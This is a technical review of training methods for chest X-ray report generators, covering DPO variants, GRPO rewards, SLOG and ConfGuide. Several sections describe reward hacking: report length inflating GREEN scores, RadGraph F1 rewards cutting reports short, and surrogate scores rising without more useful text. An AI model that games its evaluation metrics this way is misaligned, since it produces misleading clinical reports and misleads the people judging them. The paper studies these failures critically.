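CheXagent's average score before tuning was about 0.25, which is what a draft with two matches and six significant errors would get. Adding one correct finding and two more significant errors raises that score to $3/11 = 0.27$, even though the report is now more misleading. If GREEN counts a repeated finding as another match, repeating a correct finding raises the score without risking a new error. The preferred reports in the training pairs were also slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 56.3 words versus 52.7, and DPO can amplify this small bias.

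As a remedy, Hein and colleagues introduced a length-controlled score:

$$\text{LC-GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max(\text{draft length}/\text{reference length},\ 1)}$$

A 140-word draft with a GREEN score of 0.60 and a 58-word reference gets an LC-GREEN score of $0.60/2.41 = 0.25$. Choosing the settings by LC-GREEN reduced the average report length after DPO to 68.7 words. But Hein and colleagues did not rebuild the preference pairs, to save computing, so the training data still favoured longer reports. LC-GREEN also penalises only drafts longer than the reference, and it penalises a useful extra sentence as much as a repetition. Some repetition remained after tuning. One report from the tuned CheXagent-2 stated twice that there was no pneumothorax and twice that there was no effusion.

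### Other sources of "better" and "worse" reports

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Radiology Report Generation via Multi-objective Preference Optimization*, start from the idea that some radiologists care more about fluent text and others more about clinical accuracy. Their method, MPO, uses reinforcement learning without pairs. The model receives a preference vector, a list of weights that add up to one, together with the X-ray. On MIMIC-CXR, the reward for a report $Y$ is

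$$R(Y) = p_1 \cdot \text{BLEU-1}(Y) + p_2 \cdot \text{F1}(Y)$$

where BLEU-1 counts single words shared with the reference and F1 comes from CheXbert labels. After training, a user can change the weights without retraining the model.

The same group's next method, OISA, does use preference pairs. In *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (2025), Xiao, Shi and colleagues have a small model write reports, then group them by CheXbert label and score them with RadCliQ, RadGraph F1 or GREEN. They pair each of the best reports in a group with a random lower-scoring report from the same group, which serves as the rejected one and usually describes another patient. The model tuned on these pairs writes the reports for the next round, for three rounds in all.

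Other methods treat the radiologist's report as the better one and only have to find a worse one. Liu, Wei and colleagues, in *RRG-DPO*, find the 20 training reports most similar to the reference and reject the one whose CheXbert labels differ most from the reference's. The distance is one minus the share of labels the two reports have in common. If the reference has a pneumothorax and an effusion and the similar report has only an effusion, the distance is $1 - 1/2 = 0.5$. Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues (2025), in *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation*, reject a random report about another patient.

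Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, describe a method called DPO-Clin that uses the model's own draft as the rejected report. GPT-4o produces the preferred report by rewriting that draft to match the facts in the reference while keeping the draft's style.

| Method | Better report | Worse report | Clinicians' judgements of outputs |
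|---|---|---|---|
| CheXalign | Highest-scoring of the model's four drafts | Lowest-scoring of the four | One radiologist marked errors in 18 reports |
| MPO | No pairs: a higher weighted score | No pairs: a lower weighted score | None reported |
| OISA | High-scoring draft from the model | Random lower-scoring draft from a group with the same labels | None reported |
| RRG-DPO | Radiologist's report | Similar real report with conflicting findings | None reported |
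| Random DPO | Radiologist's report | Random real report | One radiologist compared reports for 100 cases |
| DPO-Clin | Model's draft with its facts corrected by GPT-4o | Model's original draft | None reported |

Both radiologists judged the outputs after training, so no clinician's judgement of an output changed any model's weights. Endoscopists labelled data for a program used in DPO-Clin that extracts medical terms from endoscopy reports, but this did not involve judging drafts.

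All six methods raised at least some automatic scores. On MIMIC-CXR, OISA raised GREEN from 0.289 to 0.341, and RRG-DPO raised the F1 of an older model, R2Gen, from 0.276 to 0.360. However, in their comparisons with other systems, MPO and OISA take the best value of each metric from different weight settings, so no single setting achieved all of the reported scores.

The results of RRG-DPO and Random DPO appear to conflict on whether random reports work as the rejected examples. In RRG-DPO, Liu and colleagues tried random reports on one model, and all nine metrics got worse, with F1 falling from 0.380 to 0.359. With their own choice of rejected report and an adapted loss, F1 rose to 0.443. They suggest that random reports are too easy to tell apart from the reference. In Random DPO, however, Samokhin and colleagues report improvements of up to 5%. On MIMIC-CXR, RadCliQ improved by between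 0.6% and 2.6% for the five models they tested. The gains were larger on Stanford's CheXpert Plus, but three of the five models got slightly worse on IU X-Ray.

The two papers used different models and training settings, so both results may be right. Some of Random DPO's gain could come from further training on real reports rather than from the preference comparison. Samokhin and colleagues do not include a model given the same amount of extra SFT, which would test this.

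A rejected report can also be partly right. If a patient has a pneumothorax and a normal-sized heart, only the first sentence of "No pneumothorax. Normal heart size." is wrong, but DPO penalises both. Liu and colleagues therefore create a third report by deleting the conflicting sentences from the rejected one, and add a penalty if training makes the remaining text less likely than it was before training.

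Hu and colleagues focus on differences in style. A radiologist's report and a model's draft differ in wording and order as well as in findings, and DPO rewards all these differences together. When Hu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's rewrites with the original references, BLEU rose slightly but F1 across the 14 labels fell from 0.654 to about 0.64. The rewrites also depended on a program that listed the factual differences between the two reports. Without that list, a simpler version of the method scored 0.615, below the untuned model's 0.627.

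DPO-Clin also makes the model rely more on the image. It finds a training X-ray that the faulty draft would describe correctly, and reverses the preference for that X-ray. "No pneumothorax" is then the worse report for one image and the better one for the other, so the model can't succeed by always favouring the same wording. DPO-Clin gives every token in a report equal weight. Lu and colleagues weight tokens by their diagnostic importance, but they use reinforcement learning instead of DPO, and software estimates the importance.

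### RadCliQ and RadGraph F1 as rewards

Most of these papers change several things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the judge. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025), Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training the same model, RadVLM, with four different rewards.

They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method like the one Seo and colleagues used for captions. The model writes eight reports for an X-ray, and a reward function scores each against the reference report. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each report's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Unlike DPO on a fixed set of pairs, GRPO keeps scoring new reports as the model changes.

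| Reward | RadCliQ (lower is better) | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 1.14 | 49.0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 0.86 | 57.0 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 0.93 | 56.5 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 0.92 | 56.0 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 | 1.20 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 93 |

Preference tuning with RadCliQ, BERTScore or GLEU (a relative of BLEU) improved all seven metrics in the study, and RadCliQ gave the best result on four. RadCliQ is partly made up of BERTScore and RadGraph F1, so some of those gains were almost guaranteed. The rise in GREEN is more independent evidence of improvement.

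Using RadGraph F1 as the reward cut the average report length by more than half and made every other metric worse. RadGraph F1 itself rose less than it did with the other three rewards. This may be partly because the developers trained on a "complete" version of the metric and tested on a "partial" one.

Gundersen and colleagues call this reward hacking but do not explain how it works. F1 offers a likely explanation. If a draft contains $c$ items, the reference contains $r$, and $m$ of them match, then

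$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{c+r}$$

Adding one more item raises the $F_1$ score, on average, only if the item's chance of matching is above $F_1/2$. For a model that scores about 0.2, the threshold is 0.1. "No pneumothorax" will often exceed this threshold, but "Small right apical pneumothorax" may not if the metric also requires the size, side and position to match. If it doesn't, the model scores higher on average by leaving the sentence out, even when the X-ray suggests it is true.

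GREEN and RadGraph F1 therefore led to opposite faults. Extra statements could raise a report's GREEN score even when most of them were wrong, while omitting an uncertain finding could raise its RadGraph F1 score. *REVA-PO* (2026) describes another weakness of RadGraph F1, which largely ignores grammar and so can score a string of common medical terms above a coherent report. In that study too, training on RadGraph F1 improved the RadGraph F1 score, but other scores were lower than after training on BLEU-4.

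### What an old report reveals about preferences

CheXalign's subtitle accurately describes its method as preference tuning "without human feedback". Some other papers claim a connection to human preferences. Xiao and colleagues describe MPO as the first study to align a report generator with human preferences, and say OISA's metrics "represent radiologists' varying preferences". Liu and colleagues refer to radiologists' preference for clinical accuracy.

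MPO's claim is the weakest. Its preference vector sets the balance between two metrics, BLEU-1 and F1, and the paper does not test whether any balance matches what a radiologist wants. Moving all the weight from BLEU-1 to F1 lowers BLEU-1 from 0.416 to 0.392 and raises F1 from 0.316 to 0.353. In a published example, the report with all the weight on BLEU-1 omits a mildly enlarged heart that the other version mentions. A radiologist would be unlikely to choose the first version for its fluency.

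For OISA, Xiao and colleagues argue that RadCliQ and GREEN correlate strongly with radiologists' evaluations. But according to *RadRef*, report length alone has a Kendall's tau of 0.546 with the number of errors radiologists counted in the ReXVal reports, compared with 0.52 for RadCliQ. The two calculations may differ slightly, but a judge can evidently do well on this test without recognising errors. Part of the correlation comes from differences between X-rays, whereas preference tuning usually needs a judge to rank drafts for the same X-ray.

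GREEN did less well on that task, choosing the same report as two radiologists only 62% of the time in its own developers' comparison. At the same 38% error rate, about 30,000 of CheXalign's GREEN pairs would be in the wrong order. The real share is probably lower because CheXalign compares the best of four drafts with the worst. Random mistakes would also partly cancel out over so many pairs, but a consistent bias, such as one towards longer reports, would not.

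Newer judges have more direct support. For *CRIMSON* (2026), three cardiothoracic radiologists rated two reports for each of 100 cases on a scale from 1 to 5. The CRIMSON judge's score differences had a Kendall's tau of 0.64 with the radiologists' average rating differences, and a later judge did equally well, according to *RadMatch* (2026). However, *RadMatch* notes that every released pair contains one MedGemma report and one GPT report. A judge might score well partly by telling the two kinds of text apart, which would not help it rank several drafts from one model. The radiologists also rated correctness relative to the reference report.

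That reference is a demonstration by one radiologist. It is good evidence of what the X-ray shows. If the reference puts the pneumothorax on the right, a draft that puts it on the left is probably wrong. The reference is much weaker evidence of which draft the radiologist would prefer, because they never saw the drafts. It can't show whether they would rather correct a missed pneumothorax or an invented effusion, or whether they would welcome a mention of an old fracture that they had left out.

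A reference report also reflects its writer's habits. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) describes rewriting reference reports to follow other reporting practices while keeping the clinical interpretation. Radiologists reviewed 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports, and rated the rewritten version at least as realistic in 92.7% of pairs. Most of the metrics in the study still scored drafts differently depending on which version was the reference. A model tuned on such scores may learn one radiologist's reporting habits as though all radiologists preferred them.

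The best defence of these methods is that every radiologist prefers a true report to a false one. This defence is stronger for RRG-DPO and DPO-Clin, which build their pairs around conflicting findings, than for a reward based on shared words. But it doesn't show which true statements matter most. Xiao and colleagues concede that their metrics "may not be consistent with the actual needs of clinicians". Hein and colleagues write that their study needs a thorough evaluation by radiologists to be complete.

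None of the papers on these six methods, nor the RadVLM study, reports a blinded reader study. For CheXalign, a radiologist examined reports for only three cases, which the researchers had selected. For Random DPO, a radiologist with 15 years' experience compared reports from the original and tuned models for 100 cases, preferring the tuned model in 33 and the original in 7, and calling the other 60 ties. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 40 decided cases would occur less than once in 10,000 trials. This is the best evidence that any of these methods produced reports a radiologist preferred, but it comes from one person. Samokhin and colleagues do not state whether that person knew which model had written each report.

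One of their published examples also shows why the judgement needs care. They present the tuned model's report as containing more clinical detail, but it describes a large effusion on the right and then a "small to moderate" effusion on the same side. The radiologist's report mentions no effusion.

A blinded comparison of 500 pairs of reports, at five minutes per pair, would take a radiologist about 42 hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is roughly $8,300 for one radiologist, or $25,000 for three. The cost of ranking drafts for 80,000 X-rays is a good reason to automate the training data, but it doesn't explain the lack of a 500-pair comparison.

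## Training a report generator on the quality of the decisions it leads to

SLOG (Surrogate-based Learning to Guide) trains a report generator on a prediction of whether someone who reads its text will decide correctly. Comparing a draft with an old report doesn't show how the draft will affect its reader's decisions. Banerjee and colleagues outlined the idea in 2023 without tuning a generator. Banerjee, Teso and colleagues developed and tested the full method in *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models* (2024; latest version March 2026).

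### Deferring a case or guiding the reader

Learning to guide, the approach behind SLOG, is a response to learning to defer, in which software assigns each case to either a machine or a human. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing learning to defer in 2018. Older systems gave the human any case the machine was unsure about. Madras and colleagues trained the assignment rule on the combined results of machine and human, so the machine can keep a difficult case if the human would probably do worse.

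Given 1,000 chest X-rays, such a system might decide 600 itself and send 400 to a radiologist. Banerjee and colleagues object that the radiologist gets no help with those 400, which are typically the hardest, and may accept the machine's answers to the other 600 without much thought. In learning to guide, the machine writes a text about each of the 1,000 X-rays and a physician makes every decision. But physicians might not read these texts any more critically than they would the machine's answers.

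Deferral also has a mathematical limit, which *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) derives. Suppose that for patients like this one the machine is right with probability $a_M$ and the physician with probability $a_H$, and that the machine keeps the case with probability $s$. The expected accuracy is

$$s\,a_M + (1-s)\,a_H$$

which can't exceed the larger of $a_M$ and $a_H$. A decision based on what both of them know can do better. Say 10% of similar patients have pneumonia. The machine detects a faint pattern that is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others, and the physician knows of a symptom that is also five times as common. (The numbers are invented, and the two clues are assumed to be independent.) Either clue alone raises the probability of pneumonia from 10% to 36%, so the machine and the physician would each decide against it. Together the clues raise it to 74%. A text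 that describes the pattern gives the physician both clues, but deferral never brings them together.

In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested something similar on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. Radiologists alone were correct on 91.9% of decisions, the AI alone on 92.0%, and radiologists with AI assistance on 92.3%. Ordinary deferral, in which the system either leaves a case to the AI or sends it to an unassisted radiologist, reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. When the system had the third option of sending the radiologist the AI's output with the case, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and about 38% of cases went to a radiologist.

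That is a large gain, but the best version needed only the name of the condition as input, so it chose a reader for each condition rather than for each patient. The researchers also had to pool the radiologists' readings, because different radiologists had read different images. They found the same pattern on two larger datasets, but had to simulate the AI-assisted readings. The AI assisted the radiologists with predictions rather than a written report, and it still decided most cases by itself.

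Deferral can also change how the human performs. According to *Too Much of the Same* (2026), deferral systems tend to send people a disproportionate share of the rarer class, and a long run of similar cases may affect their accuracy. Developers usually assume it doesn't. SLOG depends on a similar assumption, that readers will respond to the tuned generator's text as they did to the text used to collect feedback.

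### SLOG's losses and its loop

Banerjee and colleagues want training to concentrate on the statements that matter for the decision at hand, even at the expense of other details. SFT can't prioritize those statements because it gives every token the same weight. They accept that a perfectly accurate report would be ideal guidance for any decision, but real generators fall far short of that.

The method has four steps:

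1. The developers take a generator that already writes findings from X-rays.
2. For a subset of the training X-rays, a reader uses the text to decide whether each of $d$ conditions is present. The developers rate each decision against the correct answer, or ask another expert to rate it.
3. They train a quality surrogate to predict those ratings from the X-ray and the text.
4. They freeze the surrogate and tune the generator for several rounds. In each round, the generator writes about a random batch of X-rays, the surrogate scores the results, and an update raises the predicted quality.

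Only the second step needs a reader. The X-rays in the fourth step don't need labels, so the developers can use as many as they have.

The surrogate doesn't take words as input. It receives the image $x$ and an embedding $z$, the numerical representation of the text that the generator has produced. With $q_i$ for the rating of the decision on condition $i$, and $\sigma_i$ for the surrogate's prediction of it, the surrogate's loss is

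$$\mathcal{L}_{surr} = \frac{1}{|D_{surr}|}\sum_{(x,z,q)\in D_{surr}} \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{CE}\big(q_i,\ \sigma_i(x,z)\big)$$

where $D_{surr}$ is the rated subset and CE is the cross-entropy. Suppose the draft reads "No pneumothorax or effusion", and the emergency physician therefore gets the pneumothorax wrong and the effusion right. The ratings are 0 and 1. If the surrogate had predicted a 70% chance of a correct decision on the pneumothorax and 90% on the effusion, its loss would be $(-\ln 0.3 - \ln 0.9)/2 = 0.65$. Training would lower the 70%.

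The generator's loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SLOG} = \mathrm{CE}(\gamma, D_{train}) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_{tune}|}\sum_{(x,z)\in D_{tune}} \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i(x,z)$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss of the generator $\gamma$ on radiologists' reports, $D_{train}$, which helps the generator retain its ability to describe X-rays. The second term is the average predicted quality on the tuning images, $D_{tune}$, weighted by $\lambda$. Each batch contains equal numbers of examples for the two terms.

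The choice of $\lambda$ determines how strongly predicted quality affects the loss. Suppose tuning raises the average predicted quality from 0.65 to 0.85. With $\lambda = 10$, the loss falls by $10 \times 0.20 = 2.0$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it falls by only 0.002. If the text loss is averaged over a 50-token report, raising the probability of a single word from 0.20 to 0.22 would lower the loss by about as much.

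Banerjee and colleagues trained two report generators, setting $\lambda$ to 10 for R2Gen but to 0.01 for the version of R2GenCMN that a physician later evaluated. A decision term weighted this lightly can still have some influence late in training, once the text loss has nearly levelled off, but part of any difference from ordinary fine-tuning could be chance variation between training runs.

Predicted quality should lie between 0 and 1, but the published average for R2GenCMN is 1.85 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.02 after SLOG. These scores may be log-odds, which would correspond to probabilities of about 86% and 88%. If the loss also uses log-odds, raising a prediction from 99% to 99.9% lowers the loss as much as raising one from 50% to 91%. The generator could then lower its loss by raising the predicted quality of easy decisions, without helping with difficult ones.

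In the 2023 outline, Banerjee and colleagues planned to refit the surrogate in every round, because tuning changes the generator's embeddings. The later version keeps the surrogate frozen, which requires less feedback but makes it less reliable as the embeddings move away from its training data. In Seo and colleagues' captioning experiment, the reward model that gave a full stop a score above 0.9 failed for a similar reason.

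The feedback in the outline was also much cruder. For each old report, the researchers added one point for every condition that an automatic labeller marked as present and subtracted one for every condition it marked as absent. Most of the conditions mentioned in a correct report on a healthy chest are absent, so the report would get a negative score. The later version avoids this problem by rating individual decisions.

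### Why SLOG doesn't need a policy gradient

In RLHF, the reward model scores finished text, which the generator builds by picking one token at a time. These choices are discrete, with nothing between "no" and "small", so calculus can't be used to find how a slight change in the generator's parameters would alter the score. Policy-gradient methods therefore have to work by trial and error.

An embedding changes smoothly with the generator's parameters $\theta$, so SLOG can use the chain rule:

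$$\nabla_\theta\, \sigma(x, z_\theta) = \frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z_\theta}{\partial \theta}$$

If two drafts score 0.65 and 0.85, a policy gradient reflects only that the second was better. SLOG's gradient is computed from a single draft and specifies how to adjust every component of the embedding to raise the score. Banerjee and colleagues describe SLOG as a variant of RLHF that replaces reinforcement learning with this more direct approach.

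The disadvantage is that a small change in the embedding can raise the predicted quality without changing any tokens in the report the physician reads, so a higher score doesn't guarantee a more useful report. A policy gradient avoids this problem because it uses scores assigned to the text itself.

SLOG also differs from RLHF in the feedback it uses. Each rating concerns one decision made after reading one text, so SLOG needs no pairs of texts and no Bradley-Terry model, and two drafts that miss the pneumothorax each get a 0 for it. SLOG uses the text loss, rather than a Kullback-Leibler penalty, to stop the generator from drifting.

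### A test with coloured shapes

Banerjee and colleagues first tried SLOG on ClevR, a collection of computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders. They used 60,000 images for training and 15,000 for testing. A generator learned to describe each scene, and a model acting as the decision-maker had to identify which of six rules the scene satisfied, such as containing "one large rubber cube and one sphere".

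One published scene includes a large green sphere and a large brown metal cube, but no large rubber cube. A description that calls the brown cube purple changes none of the six answers, but one that calls it rubber changes the answer to the rule above from no to yes. SFT treats each error as one wrong word, while feedback on decisions penalises only the second.

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that learning to guide was effective on this task. The task is a reasonable check that the method can work when the correct answers are certain, but ClevR's rules are much simpler than a diagnosis, and a radiologist's impression is a less reliable source of correct answers.

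### Fourteen chest conditions and a simulated clinician

The main experiment used MIMIC-CXR. The team kept only reports with both findings and an impression, which left 125,417 for training and 1,624 for testing. The decisions concerned the 14 categories of the CheXpert labeller, which include pneumothorax, pneumonia and fracture, along with "Support Devices" (such as tubes and pacemakers) and "No Finding".

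No physician supplied feedback for training. The ratings came from a clinician proxy in the following way:

- The CheXpert labeller extracted the 14 labels from radiologists' impressions, for 10% of the training reports. These labels served as the correct decisions.
- The researchers trained the clinician proxy, a neural network, to predict the labels from an X-ray and the radiologist's findings.
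- The proxy then made decisions from generated text as well as from real findings. Each decision got a 1 if it matched the label and a 0 if it didn't.
- The surrogate learned to predict these ones and zeros.

The researchers divided the data into five parts and always collected ratings on the part they had left out when training the proxy. Otherwise, the proxy's decisions would have looked better than they were. Banerjee and colleagues say that they simulated the decisions for reproducibility. The abstract's phrase "modicum of human feedback" is misleading for this experiment because the only human contribution was the old reports, which are demonstrations rather than feedback. A draft could correctly report a pneumothorax and still get a 0 because the proxy misread it or because the radiologist hadn't repeated the finding in the impression.

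The surrogate appeared to predict the ratings well. An early version of the paper gives F1 scores of 93.9 for fractures and 73.1 for pneumothorax, but only 56.3 for pneumonia. But high scores are easier to reach for rare conditions. If almost nobody has a fracture, a proxy that always answers "no fracture" is nearly always right, and a surrogate can learn to predict "correct" every time.

### What SLOG gained

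Banerjee and colleagues compared three versions of each generator: the pretrained model, the same model after ordinary fine-tuning ($\lambda = 0$), and the model after SLOG. For R2Gen, at least, the last two versions had the same number of extra training rounds, a control that the study of Random DPO lacked. Software made the decisions in this test too. The table gives the micro-F1, a single score calculated from the pooled decisions on all 14 conditions.

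| Generator | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | SLOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | 32.19 | 32.55 | 33.91 |
| R2GenCMN | 29.53 | 31.34 | 32.04 |
| R2GenMamba | 29.71 | 30.97 | 32.90 |

SLOG did best in all three cases, beating ordinary fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points. The macro-F1, which gives each condition equal weight, rose by 1.0 to 2.5 points. When the researchers repeated the evaluation with CheXbert, SLOG again had the highest micro-F1 for every generator, exceeding fine-tuning by 6.6, 3.3 and 1.0 points. BLEU hardly changed, so the gains didn't make the generated reports less similar to real ones.

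The consistency is encouraging, but the gains are small and the papers' tables give no confidence intervals for them. Nearly all of R2Gen's net gain in correct positive decisions came from one condition, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), where recall rose from 40.1% to 52.2%. Overall recall after SLOG was still about 34% for each generator, so the decisions missed roughly two thirds of the conditions in the radiologists' impressions.

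For three to five of the 14 categories, F1 was zero even after SLOG. No version of any generator led to any correct positive decisions on fractures or on "Pleural Other", the category for less common problems of the lung's lining. The percentages for pneumothorax are based on 30 cases in the test set. For each generator, four of these cases were correctly identified and 26 were missed in decisions based on SLOG's reports, compared with four, three and four correctly identified after ordinary fine-tuning.

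SLOG can't much improve how a generator reports a condition it barely recognises. Banerjee and colleagues considered applying SLOG to LLaVA, a general vision-language model, but didn't because the model's starting micro-F1 was only 13.66. They concede that SLOG "cannot dramatically improve" a pretrained model. All three generators they used were small specialised systems, so it isn't clear how much SLOG would add to a stronger model such as MedGemma.

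One example also shows how much the 14 labels leave out. The radiologist described an opacity at the base of the right lung, possibly due to fluid, collapsed lung tissue or consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus). The R2Gen version tuned with SLOG mentioned all three, which should help it match the labels. But it reported fluid on both sides and described it as "again seen", although the generator had no earlier image.

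### How many labelled cases the surrogate needs

Ten percent of the training set is about 12,500 reports. Banerjee and colleagues repeated the R2GenCMN experiment using smaller shares to train the proxy and the surrogate.

| Share of training reports with labels | Approximate number | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 0 | 31.34 | 19.12 |
| 1% | 1,250 | 31.89 | 19.72 |
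| 5% | 6,270 | 32.06 | 20.12 |
| 10% | 12,540 | 32.04 | 20.25 |

They conclude that limited feedback is enough. If so, real physicians could provide it. At five minutes a case, decisions on 1,250 drafts would take about 104 hours and cost roughly $21,000 at an assumed $200 an hour.

If $\lambda$ was 0.01 here too, however, the surrogate may have had so little influence that its quality hardly mattered, and the half-point gain over fine-tuning could be due to chance. Training a surrogate on randomly shuffled ratings would be a simple check. If SLOG still beat ordinary fine-tuning, the decisions couldn't be the reason for the gain.

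### One pulmonologist, 55 X-rays

A physician took part only after training. Two versions of R2GenCMN, one tuned with SLOG and the other with ordinary fine-tuning, wrote reports for the same 55 X-rays. A pulmonologist with three years of clinical experience read the reports in random order, without being shown the model's name, and decided which of the 14 conditions were present.

The paper doesn't state whether the pulmonologist also saw the X-rays. If not, the test measured how well the text conveyed the right labels, rather than how much it would help a physician who can check the image. The pulmonologist's recall, 36% with the fine-tuned model and 46% with SLOG, was low enough to suggest they relied heavily on the text. If the images were available, the pulmonologist saw each one twice and might have remembered it.

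The overall micro-F1 was 29.5 with ordinary fine-tuning and 31.8 with SLOG. Those scores are based on 55 patients, who had 100 positive labels in total.

| Condition | Found with fine-tuned model | Found with SLOG | False positives, fine-tuned | False positives, SLOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 16 | 17 |
| Lung opacity | 4 of 23 | 7 of 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Lung lesion | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 | 13 |
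| Pleural effusion | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 5 | 9 |
| Pneumothorax | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 | 5 |
| No Finding | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 13 | 11 |
| All 14 categories | 36 of 100 | 46 of 100 | 108 | 143 |

SLOG's reports led to 10 more correct positives and 35 more false ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost $r$. The fine-tuned model has 64 misses and 108 false alarms, and SLOG has 54 and 143, so SLOG is better only if

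$$54r + 143 < 64r + 108 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r > 3.5$$

A miss must therefore count more than 3.5 times as much as a false alarm. Leaving out "No Finding" and "Support Devices", which aren't diseases, raises the threshold to 3.8.

Banerjee and colleagues argue that over-detection is often considered less risky in medicine than missing a disease. For many conditions, a ratio above 3.5 is plausible, because a missed disease can do serious harm and a false alarm may mean only another scan. But the trade-off varied widely between conditions. SLOG found three more cases of an enlarged heart for one extra false alarm, but only one more lung lesion for ten extra false alarms. For pneumothorax and pleural effusion, it was worse at any ratio, since it added false alarms without finding any more cases.

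SLOG also had lower accuracy overall, even though accuracy is the measure closest to its training objective. The surrogate's ratings reward correct decisions and count a miss and a false alarm as equally wrong. The pulmonologist made 770 decisions with each model's reports, and 598 (77.7%) were correct with the fine-tuned model, compared with 573 (74.4%) with SLOG.

The method could treat some errors as worse than others, because a rating can take any value between 0 and 1. Developers who consider a miss 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm could rate a correct decision 1, a false alarm 0.71 and a miss 0. They could also give a pneumothorax more weight than a pacemaker, instead of weighting all 14 equally. Physicians would have to set these values, but only once for each decision task, whereas HealthBench needs separate weights for every case.

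As part of the same pattern, F1 on "No Finding" fell from 30.8 to 9.5, as the pulmonologist recognised only one of the nine normal X-rays instead of four. In an emergency department, that could mean unnecessary scans and longer waits for healthy people.

With 55 patients, few of these differences are certain. The 95% interval for "No Finding" runs from 8 to 53 with the fine-tuned model and from 0 to 29 with SLOG. For consolidation, which only three patients had, SLOG's interval runs from 0 to 86. Two categories had no positive cases, although the sampling was meant to include at least one positive case of each.

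Banerjee and colleagues give no confidence interval for the totals. The counts for each condition show that the 10 extra detections are the net of at least 15 gains and 5 losses. A sign test on that split gives a p-value of 0.04, but this is the most favourable case, because gains and losses within a condition may have cancelled out. The test also treats the 14 decisions about each patient as independent. The rise in false positives would be significant on the same test however many individual cases changed in each direction, so the evidence is stronger for more false alarms than for more detections.

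### ConfGuide: guidance without fine-tuning

The same group has since tried to guide physicians without training the generator on decisions. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026) describes SLOG's fine-tuning as computationally demanding and proposes an alternative, ConfGuide. An existing classifier estimates the probability of each of the 14 conditions, and ConfGuide flags those above a threshold. MedGemma then writes two or three sentences for and against each flagged condition, and the reader decides which of the flagged conditions are present.

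The threshold comes from conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to keep the average share of missed conditions below a chosen limit. The team used 202 X-rays to set the threshold and chose a limit of 45%, which is very high for a safety measure. On 500 test X-rays, the first stage missed 43% of the conditions present, and the reader could not restore them. A limit of 10% to 15% would have cut the misses to about 9%, but the system would have flagged an average of 11.6 of the 14 conditions per X-ray, giving the reader little guidance about where to look.

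Language models again stood in for physicians. With GPT-4o-mini as the reader, adding MedGemma's arguments to the X-ray and flags raised micro-F1 from 47.1 to 50.8. With Qwen3-VL-8B, it rose from 42.3 to 48.9. These gains are larger than SLOG's gains over ordinary fine-tuning, though the two experiments used different data and comparisons.

For pneumothorax, however, the arguments made detection worse. The first stage flagged eight of the nine cases, along with about 300 false alarms. Qwen confirmed two of the nine without the arguments and none with them, while GPT-4o-mini confirmed none either way. Two clinicians also tried ConfGuide, making 15 decisions each. Banerjee and colleagues report that it helped with some conditions and failed with a minority, and that only a much larger study could show whether it improves physicians' decisions.

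## Whether text that people prefer leads to better decisions

Most of the evidence for SLOG and ConfGuide comes from simulated readers, and Banerjee and colleagues themselves limit their conclusion about ConfGuide to "a simulated scenario". The argument for training on decisions instead of preferences needs support from real ones. It has three premises:

1. What readers prefer is only loosely related to how well they decide.
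2. A model can learn to predict readers' decisions from a limited sample.
3. Text that scores better with that model also leads real readers to better decisions.

Developers could use ordinary RLHF if preferences closely matched the quality of decisions. If nobody could predict decisions from a sample, every round of training would need new readers. If the gains disappeared with real readers, training on decisions would be another case of reward hacking.

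The best evidence on all three comes from outside medicine. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) introduced HD-RL, which trains a language model on predictions of what people will decide after reading its text. The readers were lay people who had to tell whether a human or an AI had written a short social-media post.

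### How HD-RL works

Shu and colleagues collected 2,260 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release. GPT-5.4 summarised each one and wrote a new post from the summary, bringing the total to 4,520. The team used 60% of the posts for collecting decisions, 25% for reinforcement learning and 15% for the final trial.

For each post in the largest group, commercial language models wrote short lists of hints about what to look for, such as informal emotional language or neatly balanced contrasts. The hints never included who had written the post, because that might anchor the reader. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions, about four for each pairing of a post with a list of hints. They were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

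HD-RL's objective is the expected quality of the reader's decision:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\sum_{a} P_H(a \mid x,e)\,U(a,y)\Big]$$

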